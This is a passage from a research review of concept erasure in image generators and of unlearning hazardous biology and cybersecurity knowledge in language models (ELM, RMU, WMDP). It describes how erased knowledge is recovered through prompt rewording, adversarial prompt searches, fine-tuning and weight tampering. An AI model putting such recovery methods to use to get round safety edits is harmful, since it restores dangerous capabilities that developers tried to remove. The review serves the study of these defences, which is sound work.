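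Filling in a hidden region is much weaker evidence, because the classifier scored the whole picture, most of which came from the original model. It recognized the object in 62% to 69% of pictures for all seven methods. Even gradient ascent scored 61.7%, against 77.7% for the original model. Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for the filled region alone, which is fairer. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9, so on this measure ESD-u erased more than gradient ascent did.

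Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, found starting noise from which erased models draw good pictures of the erased concept. The objection that the input supplies the picture is most serious here, because the starting noise contains as many numbers as the finished latent and could encode much of it. The researchers reply that these starting points are about as likely as those of ordinary images.

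The results from adding noise are the hardest to explain away, because noise contains no information about churches. Lu and colleagues used CLIP to pick the best of many attempts, which must account for some of the recovery. But a standard sampler, with only its usual randomness, already gave rates of 13.0% for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. They also sketch a proof that noise gives an erased model a positive chance of drawing the concept. The proof adds little to the evidence from the measured rates, because it assumes that traces of the concept remain, and because random noise gives every picture some tiny chance of appearing.

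### Concepts that return during ordinary fine-tuning

People who download an image model often fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own pictures. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested what this does to an erased concept. They fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had a concept erased, training each on ten other concepts in turn, from the most similar to the least. For golf balls, these ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards, with 50 generated images of each. They used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out of the training images, so any golf ball that reappeared had to come almost entirely from the model.

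The table shows how often a classifier detected the erased concept before and after all ten rounds.

| Erased concept | Original model | ESD, before → after | UCE, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 0% → 54% | 1% → 11% |
| Dog | 100% | 18% → 100% | 0% → 5% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0% → 39% | 0% → 2% |
| Brad Pitt | 68% | 3% → 54% | 4% → 24% |
| Van Gogh's style | 98% | 8% → 44% | 31% → 53% |

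Nudity also returned with ESD, rising from 24% to 73%. But the abstract's claim that unlearned concepts "will revive" is too broad. George, Dasaraju and colleagues counted a concept as revived once the classifier detected it in 30% of pictures and the CLIP score came close to the original model's. With UCE, the first four concepts in the table stayed below that threshold, and Van Gogh's style had never been fully erased. Golf balls also stayed below it with two other methods, MACE (15%) and Receler (4%). *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a defense, nevertheless describes the revival as consistent across all the methods.

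The abstract also states that "general or unrelated prompts" are enough. For golf balls, the figures suggest that related prompts helped more. ESD-u reached 34% after four rounds about golf, and 53% after three more on other sports equipment. The last three rounds, on frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards, added one point. It is hard to tell whether they added so little because their prompts were less related or because there was less left to recover by then. *From Dormant to Deleted*, by Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, reports a similar effect in image classifiers, whose accuracy on forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning that included none of those examples.

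UCE was the easiest method to defeat with constructed inputs, but it was also one of the hardest to undo by accident. This may be because UCE maps the words "golf ball" to something else, and training on pictures of golf clubs doesn't restore the meaning of those words. ESD's edit is a short run of training, which more training can partly reverse. If so, a concept that constructed inputs can easily recover may still be unlikely to reappear by accident.

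Training on the concept itself also overcomes UCE. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that a LoRA trained briefly on Van Gogh pictures brought the style back in more than 80% of images from models erased with ESD, UCE and two other methods. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, still suppressed the style in 72.5% of images. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) restored concepts erased by six methods, partly by using a few examples. These results matter for safety, but they are weaker evidence of what a model retained, because the training pictures contain the concept.

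### Does thorough erasure have to damage other concepts?

In tests by Lu and colleagues, the methods that best withstood constructed inputs also interfered most with unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent, STEREO and Task Vector left recognition of those concepts at 52% to 60%, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four methods. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that no method can avoid this trade-off when concepts overlap inside the model.

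They recorded the activations, the numbers that a cross-attention layer produces, for many prompts about each concept. The overlap κ (kappa) is the share of a concept's region of activations that other concepts also occupy. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 they estimate it at 0.89 for dogs, which share most of their region with puppies and labradors, and at 0.27 for castles. Their theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

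Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased concept, γ limits how far the activations for other concepts move on average, and L is the most that the chance of drawing a concept can change per unit of movement. To bring that chance down to ε, an edit has to move the concept's activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts share some of those activations, so theirs move too. If erasure is perfect (ε = 0) and the concepts share any activations, γ cannot be zero.

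At equal strength, erasing dogs should therefore move the neighboring concepts about 3.3 times as far as erasing castles does (0.89 divided by 0.27). With STEREO, the measured movement was 257.0 for dogs and 75.9 for castles, a ratio of 3.4.

One assumption the theorem depends on is that robust erasure must move every prompt whose activations lie in the erased concept's region. Under this assumption, even a donkey prompt that never produces a horse must move if its activations fall among those of horse prompts. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on six methods that erase horses, but that does not show that every future method must behave this way. They also measured activations at only one layer, and a better method might use information elsewhere in the network to tell horses from donkeys.

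The evidence supports a trade-off in current methods between suppressing a concept and preserving similar ones. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. Some of their prompts gave the usual context without naming the concept, since a prompt about a jockey can still produce a horse. None of the methods both suppressed the named concept in over 90% of pictures and kept over 80% of the original model's accuracy on similar concepts. UCE kept 88.6% of that accuracy but suppressed the concept in only 80.6% of pictures. STEREO suppressed the concept in 99.8% of pictures but kept 18.0% of the accuracy. Even for castles, which had low overlap with other concepts, STEREO kept only 32% of the accuracy on similar buildings. The method of Zhang and colleagues did little damage to other objects, but this result doesn't contradict the trade-off, because their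 test objects mostly had little in common and their prompts named the erased one.

The evidence on newer models is thinner. On Stable Diffusion XL, ESD damaged similar concepts more as the overlap rose, but Wang and colleagues tested only three concepts. The overlap for castles was 0.72 on that model, so overlap depends on the model as well as the concept. They also ran a version of ESD on FLUX, where it kept only 36% to 41% of the accuracy on similar concepts and at least 95% on unrelated ones. They could not measure overlap on FLUX, and they did not test styles, real people or harmful content, which are the main reasons for erasing concepts.

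How much of this damage a developer must accept depends on who will look for the concept. A company that publishes a model's weights and wants to prevent nudity must expect some users to try hard to recover it. But Lu and colleagues warn that people could also misuse erasure to suppress culturally or politically significant concepts, and avoidance may be enough for that purpose. A censor who runs an image service only needs to stop the concept's name from producing it, which UCE can often do in seconds with little damage to other concepts. The service's users would get a coherent picture of something else, and many would have no reason to suspect an edit.

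## Can a field of knowledge be erased from a language model?

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), the group's method for text, can lower a language model's score on a test of hazardous biology almost to the level of guessing, but a short run of further training can restore the whole score. Gandikota, Feucht, Bau and Samuel Marks of Anthropic introduced ELM in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), and NeurIPS published a revised version of the paper in 2025.

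A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the text so far. Knowledge of a field consists of thousands of facts, and a prompt can draw on those facts without naming the field, so redirecting a name, as UCE does, would achieve little. ELM therefore needs sample texts about the field as well as a short description of it.

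### From expert to novice

ELM uses the language model itself as a classifier. Suppose a passage about viruses follows the words "written by an expert", and then the same passage follows "written by a novice". If the model finds the passage more probable after the first label, then by the model's own probabilities it is expert writing. Let c₋ be the expert label and c₊ the novice label. The edited model should produce a text X with probability

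P_new(X) ∝ P(X) · [P(c₊ | X) / P(c₋ | X)]^η

Like ESD's formula, this divides by the probability of the unwanted concept, here expert writing. It also multiplies by the probability of an alternative, so the model has something to move toward. Bayes' rule turns the ratio of labels into a ratio that the model can compute directly, by reading the text after each label. For a single next word w, this gives

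P_new(w) ∝ P(w) · [P(w | c₊) / P(w | c₋)]^η

where every probability also depends on the text so far. Taking logarithms gives

log P_new(w) = log P(w) + η [log P(w | c₊) − log P(w | c₋)] + constant

This has the same form as the Concept Sliders formula, but it uses log probabilities instead of noise predictions, and its scale runs from expert to novice.

In an invented example with η = 1, the text so far is "The name of Harry Potter's owl is", and only three words can come next.

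| Next word | Original | As a novice | As an expert | Original × novice ÷ expert | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Snowy | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Oscar | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Each number in the last column is a product divided by the sum of the products, 1.75. The correct answer drops from the most likely word to the least likely, and the model would now usually guess "Snowy".

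The experiments used η = 500. Going from expert to novice multiplies the probability of "Snowy" by 3⅓ and that of "Oscar" by 6. Raising these factors to the 500th power gives "Oscar" practically all the probability, even though the original model gave it the lowest probability of the three. Taken literally, then, the target at this strength favors whichever word most distinguishes novices from experts, and it no longer resembles a plausible novice. This may be one reason why smaller models needed extra training to stay coherent.

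Training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms. The erase term compares the edited model's predictions with the target on excerpts from texts in the field. There are 5,000 excerpts for biology, each up to 700 characters long, and 1,000 for cybersecurity. The retain term keeps the edited model's predictions close to the original model's on other text. For the fluency term, the program uses the target probabilities to generate text that follows a stock remark that the subject is harmful and a change of topic would be more fun, and then trains the model on the generated text.

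When Gandikota and colleagues left out the retain term, the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge. Without the fluency term, the method erased slightly more, but the model wrote gibberish about the erased field. The two largest models they tried did not need the fluency term.

The method trains only a LoRA on a few early layers (layers 4 to 7 in the model they studied most), because earlier research had located factual recall in the early and middle layers. Training those layers without the low-rank limit erased more biology knowledge, but it cut the model's general-knowledge score from 58.5% to 45.2%, while the LoRA cut it to 56.6%.

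### Results on hazardous knowledge

The group set four tests for erasure. The model should lack the erased knowledge (innocence), keep its other abilities (specificity), still write fluently when the erased subject comes up (seamlessness) and resist attempts to recover the knowledge (robustness).

To measure innocence, they mainly used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues had published that spring in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It contains about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous expertise, but they are not dangerous themselves. Each has four options, so random guessing gets 25% right on average.

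Li and colleagues also introduced the main rival method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU trains a model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random vector, while ordinary text produces the same activations as before. This disrupts how the model processes the subject but doesn't specify what it should write instead.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects. The last column shows how poorly a second language model predicts the edited model's text about the erased subject, so lower numbers mean more fluent text.

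| Model | Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| | ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Original | 82.4% | 54.8% | 77.7% | 2.8 |
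| | ELM | 33.7% | 28.2% | 75.2% | 4.8 |

On Zephyr, the two methods erase about equally well, but the model writes much more fluently after ELM. The activations may explain the difference. Both methods disturb the early layers when the model reads about the erased subject, but with ELM the later layers return to normal.

ELM's large lead over RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is probably due to poor tuning of RMU. Two other teams later ran RMU on the same model and reduced its biology scores to 26% and 27%, with general knowledge scores of about 60%.

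Predictable text can score well on the fluency measure even if it doesn't answer the question. In one of the paper's samples, the reply to a question about an Epstein-Barr virus protein drifts to computer viruses and the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the text sometimes lacks semantic coherence and that their edit may be too aggressive.

### How near is "near-random"?

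Gandikota and colleagues call ELM's scores near-random, which is about right for cybersecurity but a little generous for biology. On the biology test of about 1,270 questions, random guessing would usually score within 2.5 percentage points of 25%, while ELM's scores ranged from 28.7% to 33.7% across the models. ELM removed 88% of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy in biology.

The description fits worst for the group's other subject, the Harry Potter novels. ELM lowered a Llama 2 model's score on four-option questions about the books from 66.4% to 38.3%, which removes about two thirds of the accuracy above chance. RMU lowered the score only to 51.0%, and WhoIsHarryPotter, a method designed for these books, only to 58.6%.

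Chance may also be the wrong baseline. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model that knew no biology but was good at taking tests could score well above the 25% expected by chance. A score of 30% suggests that the edit also disrupted the model's ability to exploit such clues, and it doesn't show how much biology knowledge the edit removed.

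Multiple-choice questions can also miss knowledge that a model reveals when it answers in its own words. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had the edited models answer WMDP's biology questions freely, and used another model to check whether each reply implied the correct answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time. Among the twelve methods, ELM had the highest rate, at 38%, while RMU's was 16%. Two other automatic judges ranked these three models in the same order. Fan and colleagues trained ELM with their own settings, and better tuning might have lowered its rate. Still, the original ELM paper could not have detected this problem, because it tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions and used free replies to measure fluency.

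Damage to neighboring subjects also looks worse in outside tests. The ELM paper lists slight losses on related harmless subjects as a limitation. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) reran ELM on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell only from 68.3% to 41.4%, while accuracy on high-school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 62.2%. RMU erased more of the hazardous biology and did less damage to ordinary biology. But for cybersecurity, ELM erased more than RMU, left the model's text more fluent and lowered accuracy on ordinary computer science by just one point. Ashuach and colleagues were promoting their own method, but these mixed results suggest that ELM's performance depends heavily on the subject and on tuning.

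### Does the knowledge come back?

The ELM paper offers two main kinds of evidence that the erasure is robust. First, the group trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the correct answers from the model's activations at each layer. The probes worked on the original model but did little better than guessing on the ELM model. Second, the group ran two automated searches for prompts that would make the model discuss the erased subject. The stronger search found such a prompt for the original model within 200 steps, but had found none for the ELM model after more than 5,000.

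Neither result held up well. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested simple rewordings of the questions on models edited with eight methods. One rewording, which added no biology to the question, raised the score of the ELM-edited Zephyr model from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The same rewording barely changed the scores of models edited with the other methods, including RMU.

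Jang and colleagues then repeated the probe test. With the original questions, the probes found as little in the ELM model as the group had reported, but they found the answers when the questions were reworded. A probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces, so a negative result doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. This looks like avoidance, because ELM trains the model to respond differently to text that resembles the excerpts used in training, and an unusual prompt may not trigger the new response. Fan and colleagues also found that ELM had almost no resistance to adversarial prompts, using a stronger automated search than the ELM paper did.

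Further training is a harder test of erasure, and it can't be avoided when a model's weights are public. In the group's one such test, retraining Zephyr on the erased texts raised its biology score from 29.7% to 42.2% and its cybersecurity score from 27.2% to 29.4%. The group concluded that the knowledge can return but is harder to recover.

Che, Casper and colleagues (*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, 2025) found the erased knowledge much easier to recover. They applied eight erasure methods, including ELM, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried eleven ways to get the knowledge back, some using only prompts and others altering the model. Gandikota is a co-author, so the test isn't fully independent, but he had no obvious reason to make ELM look bad. The table gives the WMDP biology scores.

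| Method | After erasure | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

By ordinary measures, ELM was one of the two best methods in this study, because it lowered the model's biology score to chance with little loss of general ability. But it was the only one of the eight methods for which tampering fully restored the original biology score. TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, resisted tampering best but left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

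Most of the knowledge that came back after retraining must have been in the model already. The runs were short, and some used only a small number of ordinary biology papers, which is far too little to teach a model a field.

RMU has the same weakness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that retraining raised an RMU-treated model's cybersecurity score from 28.7% to 54.6%; the original model scored 57.6%. According to *TamperBench* (2026), developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best have lasted several hundred in other researchers' tests.

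Two studies of much simpler networks suggest why knowledge returns so quickly. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), the network learned logical clauses, and erasing one often left the weights close to their old values. Training on unrelated clauses then moved the weights back along almost the same path. ELM also makes a small edit, a low-rank change to a few layers, so the knowledge it erases may return in a similar way.

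*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar and then on a version with some rules deleted. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but until they had been trained for much longer, they could relearn most of those rules much faster than a new network could learn them. Comparing how fast a edited network and a new one learn the same material is therefore a useful test of removal, which a brief edit such as ELM's would probably fail.

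The group also acknowledges testing ELM only in English, and results for other methods give reason for caution about other languages. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that gradient ascent on English text cut accuracy in English from 86% to 28%, but accuracy in several other languages was still 43% to 55%. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting carries over between languages, while damage to knowledge that should stay mostly does not.

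Gandikota and colleagues had warned that ELM might create "a false sense of security", because a model could retain harmful knowledge that their tests did not detect. They also warned against relying on unlearning as the only safeguard.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

If erasing knowledge after training is unreliable, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data. This had only partly worked for Stable Diffusion 2.0. O'Brien and colleagues tried it with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of hazardous biology, which was about 8% of the main training set. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

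The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous biology, they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much training as the best of the team's edits to finished models withstood. Training on unrelated text did not bring back any of the knowledge. The comparison did not include ELM, but it did include circuit breaking, which had slightly outscored ELM in the tampering study.

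*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes how much of this resistance comes from missing knowledge. The unfiltered model took 125 training updates to reach 60% accuracy on its training examples, and the filtered model took 150. Rescaling the filtered model's weights in a way that does not affect its answers reduced the number of updates to 125, and a different rescaling raised the unfiltered model's number to 225. Part of the apparent resistance may therefore depend on how the weights are scaled. But these figures measure how fast a model fits its training examples, while O'Brien's team tested whether it had learned the subject. Quick learning also does not show that the knowledge was there before, since a capable model may learn a new field quickly.

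Filtering also has practical limits. It cannot help a developer who has already trained a model, whereas ELM can edit a trained model using a few thousand excerpts. And when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models still answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the combinations of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.
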